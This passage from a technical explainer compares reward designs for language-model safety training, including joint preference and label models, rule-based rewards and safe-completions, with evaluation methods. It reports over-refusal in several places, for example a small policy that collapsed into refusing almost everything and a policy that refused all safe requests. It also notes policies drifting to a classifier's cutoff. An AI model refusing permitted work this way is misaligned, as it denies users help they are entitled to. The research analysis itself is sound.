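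A developer can stop the push at the threshold by penalising only costs above 0. The careful answer would then win at any weight, and even with the mistaken cost of +0.5 it would win until ν reached 6. But nothing would move the policy away from the threshold. Ball and Haupt (*Don't Walk the Line*, 2026) argue that a policy trained only to get past a safety classifier often produces responses close to the classifier's cutoff, where small errors let harmful answers through and block harmless ones.

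### Groups with only one label

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so safety labels don't affect the policy update when a judge marks all the responses in a group "safe" or all of them "unsafe".

Once a policy is fairly safe, all the responses in a group often get the same safety label. If 10 percent of responses are unsafe and the labels are independent, this happens in 66 percent of groups of four. At 2.45 percent, the rate that Dai and colleagues reached on their evaluation prompts, it would happen in 91 percent of groups of four and 67 percent of groups of 16. The real shares would be higher, because responses to the same prompt resemble each other.

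When all four responses have the same safety label, the policy learns only from the rest of the reward. If all four are refusals, the labels give no signal in favour of a careful answer, so a policy that refuses too much can continue to do so. If all four are harmful, a helpfulness reward will favour the most complete one, which may also be the most dangerous.

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) gives the limited information in labels as a reason to have an AI judge compare responses instead. But comparisons can also provide too little information. In one of the paper's training runs, the share of pairs the judge called equal rose from about half to three quarters. Four responses that all tie get equal rewards, just as four responses with the same label do.

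### Tests of over-refusal

XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues released in 2023, includes 250 safe prompts with alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" OR-Bench, a newer benchmark by Justin Cui and colleagues, also tests whether models refuse safe prompts. A policy that answers everything gets a perfect score on such prompts, so developers also need to test with requests that a policy should decline.

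Jiang and colleagues tested their configurable reward model on XSTest and OR-Bench. They put the word "Sure" in front of each prompt, treated the result as a response, and asked the model to classify it. The model's F1 scores were 0.941 and 0.831, compared with 0.905 and 0.630 for Llama 3.1 8B before this training. A reward model that confuses harmless requests with harmful ones would probably teach a policy to over-refuse, so these results are encouraging, but they don't measure how often a policy trained on the model refuses.

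### The weight on safety

Dai and colleagues tested the subtraction formula with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 5 or more made the policy more harmless but less helpful, and weights of 0.5 or less did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 worked better but still improved the policy less than the adjustable weight did. All seven runs used the same two scores, so the differences come from the weight, not the format of the judgments.

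OpenAI's rule-based rewards set the weights differently. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, which OpenAI has used since the launch of GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Rule-Based Rewards*.

1. Researchers write yes-or-no statements about a single response, such as whether it refuses, apologises or criticises the user. A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true.
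2. They multiply each probability by a weight and add the results to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons.
3. They fit the weights to groups of four artificial responses whose correct order they know. For a request that the policy should refuse, the group might contain a good refusal, two poor ones and an answer with the forbidden content.

The loss for each pair is max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better)), where R is the total reward. It reaches 0 only when the better response's reward is higher by at least 1. Because the loss uses the total reward, fitting makes the safety terms large enough to outweigh the helpfulness score where the rules require it, whatever that score's scale. The method uses absolute judgments to describe each response and comparisons to set the weights. A refusal ranks first for a dangerous request but below a helpful answer for a harmless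 one, so the policy doesn't get more reward just for being as harmless as possible.

Researchers on the team then judged responses from three policies without knowing which policy produced each one. The test had 283 requests that the policies should answer and 70 that they should refuse.

| Training | Responses without forbidden content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
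| Helpfulness and human safety data | 100% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness data and rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Rule-based rewards avoided most of the over-refusal that came with human safety data but led to slightly more forbidden content. The over-refusal gap was smaller on 198 prompts from XSTest, where the non-refusal rate was 99.5 percent with rule-based rewards and 95.5 percent with human safety data. The policy trained only for helpfulness also had a rate of 99.5 percent, but about 31 percent of its responses to a separate set of unsafe requests contained forbidden content.

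The researchers derived the comparisons from human annotators' ratings of responses on a scale from 1 to 7. The two methods also differ in who judged the responses and in how the judgments entered the reward, so the table does not show that absolute judgments work better than comparisons.

Another experiment, on smaller policies, comes closer to showing what the weights do. With fitted weights, the policy refused 6.3 percent of safe requests, and 5.5 percent of its responses contained forbidden content. The figures were 9.7 and 3.8 percent with weights set by hand, and 12.3 and 1.4 percent with those weights multiplied by ten. The judge and its yes-or-no judgments stayed the same throughout. The last increase in refusals is small enough to be due to chance, but overall, as in the worked example, a heavier safety term led to fewer harmful answers and more refusals.

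### The balance of the data

Mu and colleagues' first policy trained with human data refused every safe request in the evaluation. Their second, the one in the table, refused 15 percent.

The cause was a shortage of examples in which refusing was wrong. Annotators had written or chosen four responses to each prompt, but only a third of the data for safe prompts included a refusal as a poor response. The reward model was therefore trained on three times as many examples in which refusing was right as examples in which it was wrong, and it gave refusals of safe requests almost the same score as helpful answers. Safety data made up only 1 percent of the reward model's training set, but that was enough to ruin the policy.

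To correct the problem, the researchers replaced one imperfect response to each safe prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. The format of the data did not change, so the drop from refusing everything to refusing about 15 percent of safe requests came from rebalancing the data. A dataset of absolute labels could fail in the same way if annotators never saw a refusal of a harmless request, or if they were asked only whether the response was safe.

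The mix of prompts also affects refusals. When the team varied the ratio of requests the model should refuse to those it should answer during reinforcement learning, they found a clear trade-off between safety and over-refusal. Raising the overall share of safety prompts made the policy safer and slightly more likely to over-refuse. Merging a dataset of labels with one of comparisons usually changes both proportions, so a developer who sees more refusals afterwards can't assume that combining the formats caused them.

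### Weak judges and missing rewards for helpfulness

Ball and Haupt trained policies on the output of a safety classifier. If t is the probability that a response is unsafe, their reward is

|t − 0.5|,

which is highest when the classifier is certain either way. The idea is that a second copy of the classifier will filter the policy's outputs after training, and it can do so reliably only if few responses are borderline. In the main experiment they added a helpfulness score from another reward model, but they also tested the classifier's reward alone. The training data were 4,000 attempts to trick the policy into harmful answers, 880 openly harmful questions and 3,000 ordinary instructions.

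With the classifier alone, a policy with 0.5 billion parameters learned to refuse almost everything. Its harmfulness fell almost to 0, but its average helpfulness on ordinary requests fell from 3.14 to 1.24, on a scale where a flat refusal gets 1. Three larger policies, with 7, 9 and 14 billion parameters, became less harmful without becoming less helpful on ordinary requests.

A refusal easily earns this reward because the classifier rates it as safe with high confidence. The reward could rise only slightly on ordinary requests, because 99 percent of the small policy's responses to them already had a probability below 0.1 or above 0.9 before training. The refusals probably began with the harmful prompts and spread to the rest, since nothing in the reward favoured a helpful answer over a refusal. Adding the helpfulness score prevented the collapse into refusal and left the small policy more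 helpful than before training.

A clearly unsafe response scored as high as a clearly safe one, so this result doesn't show what happens when a policy learns from "safe" labels in the usual sense. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the format, because all four policies learned from the same kind of score and only one collapsed.

Classifier quality also mattered. When Ball and Haupt replaced the original 8-billion-parameter classifier with a 2-billion-parameter one, the 7-billion-parameter policy's helpfulness fell from 2.99 to 2.10. With a 125-million-parameter classifier, it fell from 3.02 to 2.71. Mu and colleagues saw a similar pattern. Their largest judge was right on about 94 percent of yes-or-no judgments and their smallest on about 44 percent, and policies trained with weaker judges refused more safe requests. A judge that can't distinguish a careful answer from a dangerous one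 may still identify a refusal, so the errors fall mostly on answers, as in the worked example.

### A ceiling on the safety score

Developers have recently put more effort into what a policy says when it can't fully comply. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a shift in training research from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives. OpenAI's safe-completions method, which the company used for GPT-5, builds this into the reward. Each response gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is

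r = h × s.

A response that fully complies with the safety policy gets s = 1, a severe violation gets s = 0, and a minor violation gets a value in between. Indirect help, such as suggesting useful alternatives, counts towards h.

Suppose the flat refusal about cleaning products has a helpfulness score h of 0.1, a refusal that offers first-aid advice has 0.3, the careful partial answer has 0.6 and the full harmful answer has 1. The first three have a safety score s of 1 and the last has 0, so the partial answer earns the highest reward (h × s = 0.6). Because s can't exceed 1, the policy has no incentive to move towards refusal once an answer passes the safety threshold. This still depends on accurate safety scores. If the judge gave the partial answer a safety score of 0.4, its reward would drop to 0.24, and the refusal with first-aid advice would earn more, at 0.3.

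*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* compares two models that differed only in their safety training. One was taught when to refuse, and the other was trained to give safe completions. Outside reviewers assessed responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated the safe-completion model's responses safe 90 percent of the time, against 87 percent for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 percent. Its share of responses with the worst safety rating was a third lower.

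An automated judge scored the helpfulness of safe responses to about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users on a scale from 1 to 4. The largest gain, more than a full point, was on malicious requests, where the new model's refusals improved because they offered alternatives instead of only declining. The gains on harmless and ambiguous requests, where over-refusal would occur, were small but statistically significant. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, some of them harmless, helpfulness rose by about half a point and safety stayed the same.

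These results suggest less over-refusal, but the study measures it through average helpfulness and does not give a separate refusal rate for harmless requests. It also changed both the training examples and the reward. The safe-completion model trained on direct answers, limited answers and refusals with alternatives, and its reward gave credit for indirect help and graded violations by severity. Since s and h are both absolute scores, the experiment does not test pairwise preferences against absolute safety labels.

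### Policies trained on joint scores

Dai and colleagues used their joint cost model to cut harmful responses from 53.08 to 2.45 percent. A policy could achieve that by refusing everything, but human judges also found the final policy much more helpful. Its Elo rating, which is based on head-to-head comparisons, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. Those gains correspond to winning about 89 and 80 percent of comparisons with Alpaca-7B, the starting model. However, many of the prompts concerned safety, and the study doesn't report a separate refusal rate for harmless requests. It dates from 2023 and used a model that was weak even then, so its results provide little evidence about current systems.

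The same study tried using a safety classifier's output as the cost, which removes the harm comparisons. The resulting policy improved much less in harmlessness. This is evidence that comparisons add something useful to labels, but the classifier's scores may also have been on a different scale, which would change how strongly a given limit pushed the policy. The study did not run the opposite test, which would train the cost model only on comparisons and keep everything else the same. When it removed the labels, it also had to stop adjusting the weight, because the adjustment needs the zero point that labels provide.

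More recently, Jiang and colleagues trained a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to follow five sets of safety rules, written for settings such as a film producer's and a public prosecutor's. The reward was the safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score. They compared their jointly trained reward model with LlamaGuard and Llama 3.1 8B. The table averages results across the five settings for REINFORCE++, a reinforcement learning method, and for reward distillation, which fits the policy to reward differences between stored responses.

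| Method and source of safety score | Safety | Helpfulness | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++, LlamaGuard | 0.73 | 4.44 | 3.25 |
| REINFORCE++, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.90 | 3.61 | 3.28 |
| REINFORCE++, joint model | 0.81 | 4.80 | 3.87 |
| Distillation, LlamaGuard | 0.70 | 4.83 | 3.31 |
| Distillation, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.87 | 4.12 | 3.51 |
| Distillation, joint model | 0.88 | 4.30 | 3.67 |

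The joint model gave the best combined score in all ten comparisons. With REINFORCE++, most of the advantage came from helpfulness, and in every setting the policies were less safe than those trained with Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers interpret this as a reduction in over-refusal. They may be right, but a less cautious policy would produce the same pattern, and they don't report how often each policy refused harmless requests.

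They also rescaled the safety model's log-odds in one setting to see how the trade-off between safety and helpfulness changed. Their model gave a better trade-off than the alternatives across the whole range, so its advantage in that setting did not depend on the choice of scale. But they did not train any policies on the versions of the reward model that lacked the guideline pairs or the new categories, so the better policies may be due more to the extra training data than to the combination of formats.

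### Changing only the judge's question

Agarwal and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the judgment format. They trained language-model agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, and gave each agent a tool for refusing. The agent made four attempts at each task. GPT-4o compared every pair of attempts, awarding 1 point for a win and half a point for a tie, so each attempt scored between 0 and 3. In a second version, GPT-4o labelled each attempt on its own as "appropriate" or "inappropriate".

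The judge received the same instructions about refusal in both versions: to favour immediate refusal of harmful tasks, penalise refusal of harmless ones, and prefer helpfulness in borderline cases. The judge therefore compared attempts on whether the agent had behaved appropriately, not on which was less harmful, so refusals had no built-in advantage.

The next table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B on a scale from 0 to 1. An injection is a malicious instruction that an attacker hides in the user's prompt or in a tool's output.

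| Measure | Before training | Pairwise judge | Single-response judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks refused | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Harm on harmful tasks | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Quality of work on harmless tasks not refused | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Successful injections, user's prompt | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Successful injections, tool output | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

The pairwise judge did better on every measure here, but each column after the first comes from a single training run. Models from six more runs with the pairwise judge refused between 0.75 and 0.94 of harmful tasks, so the drop in refusals from 0.87 to 0.79 could easily be chance. Only the differences in the quality of harmless work and in injections through tool output fell outside the 95 percent interval for the repeated runs. The quality measure leaves out refused tasks, so the drop in quality from 0.61 to 0.54 isn't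 evidence of over-refusal.

If the difference is real, it could come from the number of possible scores rather than from comparing responses. A single-response judge with a ten-point scale would also produce fewer groups with identical rewards. The judges' scores may also have carried different weight in the total reward, which included up to 2 points for correct formatting and a penalty for length. A judge with a narrower range of scores has less influence on that total.

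Pairwise judging made some models refuse more and others less. Microsoft's Phi-4 refused 43 percent of harmless tasks before training and 19 percent afterwards, while its refusals of harmful tasks fell from 94 to 88 percent. Qwen3-4B's refusals of harmless tasks rose from 13 to 23 percent. With one run per model, some of this may be noise, but a developer can't predict from the judging format alone whether a model will refuse more or less.

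Agarwal and colleagues also used only one kind of judgment in each run, so they did not test joint training. None of these policy experiments compares joint training with training on either format alone while holding the responses, question, weights and data balance constant.

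## Measuring what joint training has lost

A developer can run the missing comparison on reward models, before training any policy. The comparison needs at least three reward models: one trained on both formats, one on pairwise preferences alone and one on safety labels alone. All of them should start from the same language model and train on responses from the same source.

### Equal cost and several seeds

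If the joint model is trained on two full datasets and each single-format model on one, the joint model may do better simply because it had more data. Giving each model the same number of judgments isn't fair either, because the formats differ in price. Bansal and colleagues paid GPT-3.5 Turbo's price of $150 for 24,600 ratings and $600 for 46,500 comparisons, each made in both orders. At those prices, $600 buys about 98,000 ratings, 46,500 comparisons, or a mix of 49,000 ratings and 23,000 comparisons.

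The main drawback with human annotators is the extra time. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, asked annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with a better one. The annotators reported that this took 6 to 10 percent longer than only choosing between the two.

The equal-cost test shows whether joint training was a good use of the budget. To test whether one format damaged what the model learned from the other, researchers can train one model on only the joint model's labels and another on only its comparisons. If the joint model predicts labels worse than the labels-only model, adding the comparisons hurt label prediction.

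Training settings can easily obscure such differences. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 reward models to study their benchmark, *RewardBench 2*. With one base model and one dataset, the average score ranged from 49.8 to 63.5 percent depending on the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. A developer should therefore tune each design separately, then repeat the training with several random seeds. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, a difference between designs must be about 2.3 points to be significant at the 5 percent level with three seeds per design, or about 0.9 points with ten.

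### Crossing format with subject

To separate the effect of format from that of subject, a developer needs both comparisons and labels, for both helpfulness and harm, on the same responses. The developer could then start with a fixed set of harm labels, add one dataset of equal cost, and measure the error on new harm labels. The error rates below are invented to show how to read the result.

| Added to the harm labels | New format? | New subject? | Error on new harm labels |
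|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 13% |
| More harm labels | no | no | 10% |
| Harm comparisons | yes | no | 11% |
| Helpfulness labels | no | yes | 14% |
| Helpfulness comparisons | yes | yes | 15% |

Here, changing the format raises the error by 1 point and changing the subject raises it by 4. A developer who tried only more harm labels and helpfulness comparisons would see a gap of 5 points and might attribute all of it to the format. Compared with the first row, harm comparisons reduced the error from 13 to 11 percent, though more harm labels would have reduced it further. Both kinds of helpfulness data increased the error. If the last figure were 20 percent, the two changes together would raise the error by 5 points more than the sum of their separate effects.

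Most published studies can't separate the effect of format from the effect of subject because they pair helpfulness comparisons with harm labels, so both change together. Dai and colleagues collected helpfulness comparisons, harm comparisons and harm labels, but no helpfulness labels. HelpSteer2 excludes unsafe content, and Bansal and colleagues asked only about overall quality. Jiang and colleagues removed particular kinds of data from their model's training, but never a whole format while keeping the cost equal.

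### Accuracy by pair type

An average over all pairs can hide a loss. Suppose a test set has 700 mixed pairs and 300 same-label pairs.

| Pairs | Comparisons only | Joint training |
|---|---|---|
| 700 mixed | 94% (658 correct) | 97% (679 correct) |
| 300 same-label | 60% (180 correct) | 53% (159 correct) |
| All 1,000 | 83.8% | 83.8% |

The joint model ranks 21 more mixed pairs correctly and 21 fewer same-label pairs, so its average hasn't changed, even though its accuracy on same-label pairs is now close to chance. The average also depends on the mix of pairs. In Llama 2's safety data, which Meta did report by pair type, only 18 percent of pairs were mixed. With that mix, the joint model would score 60.9 percent and the other model 66.1 percent.

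Same-label pairs should be split into both safe and both unsafe, with a separate figure for pairs that clearly differ in severity. Chance affects the results more in small groups, so the developer should look at the pairs on which the two models disagree. If the joint model lost 30 same-label pairs and gained 9, chance would produce a result this lopsided in only about 1 of 1,000 tests. If it lost 75 and gained 54, the net loss would still be 21 pairs, but chance would produce a gap that large in about 80 of 1,000 tests.

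Correlations can mislead in a similar way. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with reference scores at 0.47 across all responses, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Most of the variation in both sets of scores was between prompts, so GPT-5 could achieve a fairly high overall correlation by recognising which prompts tended to get good responses. Choosing the response it scored highest for each prompt gave only 21 percent of the improvement over random choice that perfect choice would have given.

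Safety labels carry a lot of information about which prompts are dangerous. A jointly trained model could therefore improve its overall correlation with human harm ratings while getting worse at ranking the responses to each prompt. Reporting the correlation within prompts separately from the correlation between prompt averages would reveal this.

### Testing the zero point

The zero point needs its own test, because no comparison within a prompt can detect a prompt offset. For each topic, the developer collects labels on responses whose scores are near the threshold and fits

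P(harmful) = σ(a(C − t)),

where C is the model's harm score and t is the score at which raters are evenly split. Suppose the threshold is 0, the slope a is 1, and the results are as follows.

| Topic | Score at which raters split | Raters who say "harmful" at a score of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Household chemicals | −1 | 73% |
| Medicine | 0 | 50% |
| Fraud | 1 | 27% |

The threshold passes answers about chemicals that almost three quarters of raters would call harmful, and blocks answers about fraud that only just over a quarter would call harmful. Combining all three topics hides these errors, because raters then split at about 0 and the threshold looks correct.

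The spread of these split scores is the main result, but sampling error inflates it. With about 100 labels near the threshold, each topic's estimate has a standard error of roughly 0.2, so the estimates would differ even if the true values were identical. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.5, the true spread is about √(0.5² − 0.2²), or 0.46. To compare models whose scores have different units, the developer should use the percentages in the last column instead.

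The developer should also repeat the test for each group of raters, such as crowdworkers and specialists, using the same responses. If specialists split at a lower score than crowdworkers on every topic, they are stricter, and the developer has to decide whose standard to adopt. If the split score moves the same way for both groups from one topic to the next, the likely cause is an offset in the model, though both groups may be applying a stricter standard to some topics. Either way, one threshold won't work for every topic.

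Scoring the same stock refusal on many prompts is a check that needs no new labels. The refusal should get about the same harm score on most prompts, except those where refusing is itself dangerous. A wide spread suggests that the model shifts its scores by an amount that depends on the prompt. A narrow spread is only weak evidence that the scores are sound, because a model may score refusals consistently and still score careful answers badly.

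### Calibration error

*Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2023) gives the example of a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on 10 percent of the days given a 10 percent chance of rain. Suppose a reward model gives 100 responses a 20 percent chance of being harmful and another 100 an 80 percent chance, and raters call 30 and 70 of them harmful. The predictions are off by 10 points in each group, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.10. The model is overconfident, and multiplying all its scores, expressed as log-odds, by 0.61 would correct both groups. Measuring calibration can therefore reveal an error in the unit of the scores that accuracy would miss, because the correction moves no response across the 50 percent threshold.

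Real predictions take many values, so testers usually sort them into bins, and the measured error can depend heavily on where the bins begin and end. In an extreme case, a model gives 100 harmful responses a 49 percent chance of being harmful and 100 safe ones a 51 percent chance. The error is 0.51 if one bin ends and the next begins at 50 percent. If a single bin instead covers 40 to 60 percent, the average prediction and the observed frequency are both 50 percent, so the error is 0.

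Błasiok and Nakkiran's smoothed version, smECE, has no bins. It spreads each response's error (the outcome, 1 or 0, minus the prediction) over nearby predictions with a bell curve. Errors of opposite sign partly cancel where the curves overlap, and smECE is the total size of what remains. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), the method finds the curve width that equals the resulting error, so the tester doesn't choose it. In the extreme case, smECE is about 0.06, which is sensible because moving every prediction by one point to 50 percent would make the model perfectly calibrated.

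But a model can be perfectly calibrated without being able to detect harm. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) warns that smECE can look good for a model that always predicts the base rate. If 30 percent of responses are harmful, a model that gives every response a 30 percent chance of being harmful has no calibration error. The developer should therefore also report the label loss, which penalises such a model, or a measure of how well the scores separate harmful from safe responses.

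Calibration errors can also cancel between topics, so the developer should measure calibration separately for each topic, as with the zero point. The developer should also measure it separately for the label probabilities σ(C) and the comparison probabilities σ(C₁ − C₂). If the labels are underconfident and the comparisons overconfident, the joint loss has probably forced the same unit on both. For confidence intervals, the developer should resample whole prompts, as Landesberg does, because responses to the same prompt aren't independent.

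### Evaluating policies in both formats

The feedback format also affects the final evaluation of a policy. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratings and another on its rankings. Alpaca-7B wrote 64 responses to each of 553 new instructions, and each policy answered with the response its reward model scored highest. People then judged these answers against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. One evaluation used rankings, and the other used separate ratings converted to preferences. Both counted a tie as half a win. The table gives the gain in win rate over a randomly chosen Alpaca response.

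| Human evaluation | Ranking-trained policy | Rating-trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings | +11.2 points | +5.3 points |
| Ratings | +4.3 points | +5 points |

Each policy did better than the other when the evaluation used its own training format. The researchers call this "evaluation inconsistency". They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, and also when they converted the ratings to pairs before training, so using a different loss function for each format doesn't explain it.

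With 553 instructions, each win rate has a margin of error of up to about 4 points. The ranking-trained policy's lead of 5.9 points under rankings is near the limit of what chance could produce, and the rating-trained policy's lead of 0.7 points under ratings is well within it. It is therefore safer to conclude that the ranking-trained policy's advantage disappeared when people used ratings than that the order reversed. The rankings also cost four times as much to collect, although the team discarded almost half of them as ties, which left about as many usable comparisons as ratings. The judgments concerned general quality, so the result may not hold for harm.

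There seems to be no direct replication from 2025 or 2026, but newer studies show that evaluation format still matters. In *PersEvalBench* (2026), five AI judges assessed 403 pairs of responses for how appropriately they used the system's information about the user. The judges picked the right response in 89.0 percent of direct comparisons, but gave it the higher rating in only 63.0 percent of pairs. The ratings tied in 35.9 percent and favored the wrong response in only about 1 percent. Landesberg found something similar with GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs, where separate scores tied in 59.8 percent of pairs and direct comparisons in 3.9 percent. When the scores tied but the reference favored one response, the direct comparison picked that response 78.5 percent of the time.

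These results suggest that comparisons are better than ratings for detecting small differences, but the tasks did not include the kind of distraction that Tripathi and colleagues introduced. In their work, an assertive tone swayed comparisons much more than ratings. An evaluation should therefore use both formats and report wins, losses and ties separately. If a policy improves in only one format, the developer should check whether the other produced mostly ties before concluding that the reward model learned the quirks of its training format.

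A win rate also gives every prompt equal weight. Whitfill and Slocum describe a model that fixes a dangerous medical error on one prompt but loses narrowly on two others because of style and spelling. It gets the lower win rate, though the medical fix matters far more. They prove that no method that uses only the winner of each comparison can always identify the better model. Similarly, a jointly trained policy could win 95 percent of comparisons by being slightly more helpful, but still give instructions for making a poison in the other 5 percent. Safety labels graded by severity would reveal the problem.

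### RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 is a public benchmark with 1,865 prompts on factual accuracy, following precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. In every category but the last, a reward model has to score the one correct response above three incorrect ones, so guessing would get 25 percent.

Benchmark scores predict how well a reward model picks the best of several responses better than they predict how well it trains a policy. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses on tests of maths, coding, knowledge and other general skills, and the results had a correlation of 0.87 with the benchmark scores. They also used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. Those with very low scores produced poor policies, but those that scored from about 50 to 69 percent produced policies of almost equal quality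 if they matched the policy's base model and training prompts. One mismatched reward model scored 72.9 percent but raised the policy's average only from 54.1 to 54.5.

The benchmark is much less informative about joint training. Each of its 450 safety items compares one refusal with three responses that comply with the request. It doesn't test whether the model can order the three compliant responses by severity, and it can't detect prompt offsets. A model that always favours refusals would get every item right. Several reward models had already passed 95 percent on these items in 2025, so there is little room to measure improvement.

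The questions with several good answers come closer to what a developer needs. For "Name a color of the rainbow", every correct colour should score higher than every wrong answer, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the correct ones. A safety version could use several equally safe answers and several dangerous ones. To test for offsets as well, it would have to compare safe answers to one prompt with dangerous answers to another.

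### From symptoms to remedies

The same symptom can have several causes, so each remedy in the table is a first thing to try before rerunning the test that revealed the problem.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Designs differ no more than seeds do | Chance | Train more seeds and enlarge the test set |
| Mixed pairs improve but same-label pairs get worse | The labels outweigh the comparisons | Give comparisons more weight, or add same-label pairs that clearly differ in severity |
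| Changing the subject does damage even when the format stays the same | Helpfulness conflicts with harmlessness | Give each subject its own score |
| Raters split at different scores on different topics | Prompt offsets, or standards that vary by topic | Add borderline labels on the affected topics, or set a threshold for each |
| One group of raters is stricter on every topic | Different standards | Clarify the safety policy and use anchor responses to estimate each group's threshold |
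| Labels are underconfident and comparisons overconfident, or the reverse | One unit forced on both formats | Estimate the ratio of the units and check it with the Swait–Louviere test |
| Annotators reverse the order of responses when the format changes, more often than when they repeat the same task | The formats draw attention to different things | Rewrite the instructions, or use separate heads |
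| A policy improves in only one evaluation format | Ties in the other format, or a reward model that learned one format's quirks | Use a finer rating scale, count ties separately and train on judgments from both formats |
| The policy refuses more, but the reward model is as accurate as before | Too much weight on safety, or too few examples of bad refusals | Run over-refusal tests, rebalance the data and stop rewarding extra safety past the threshold |
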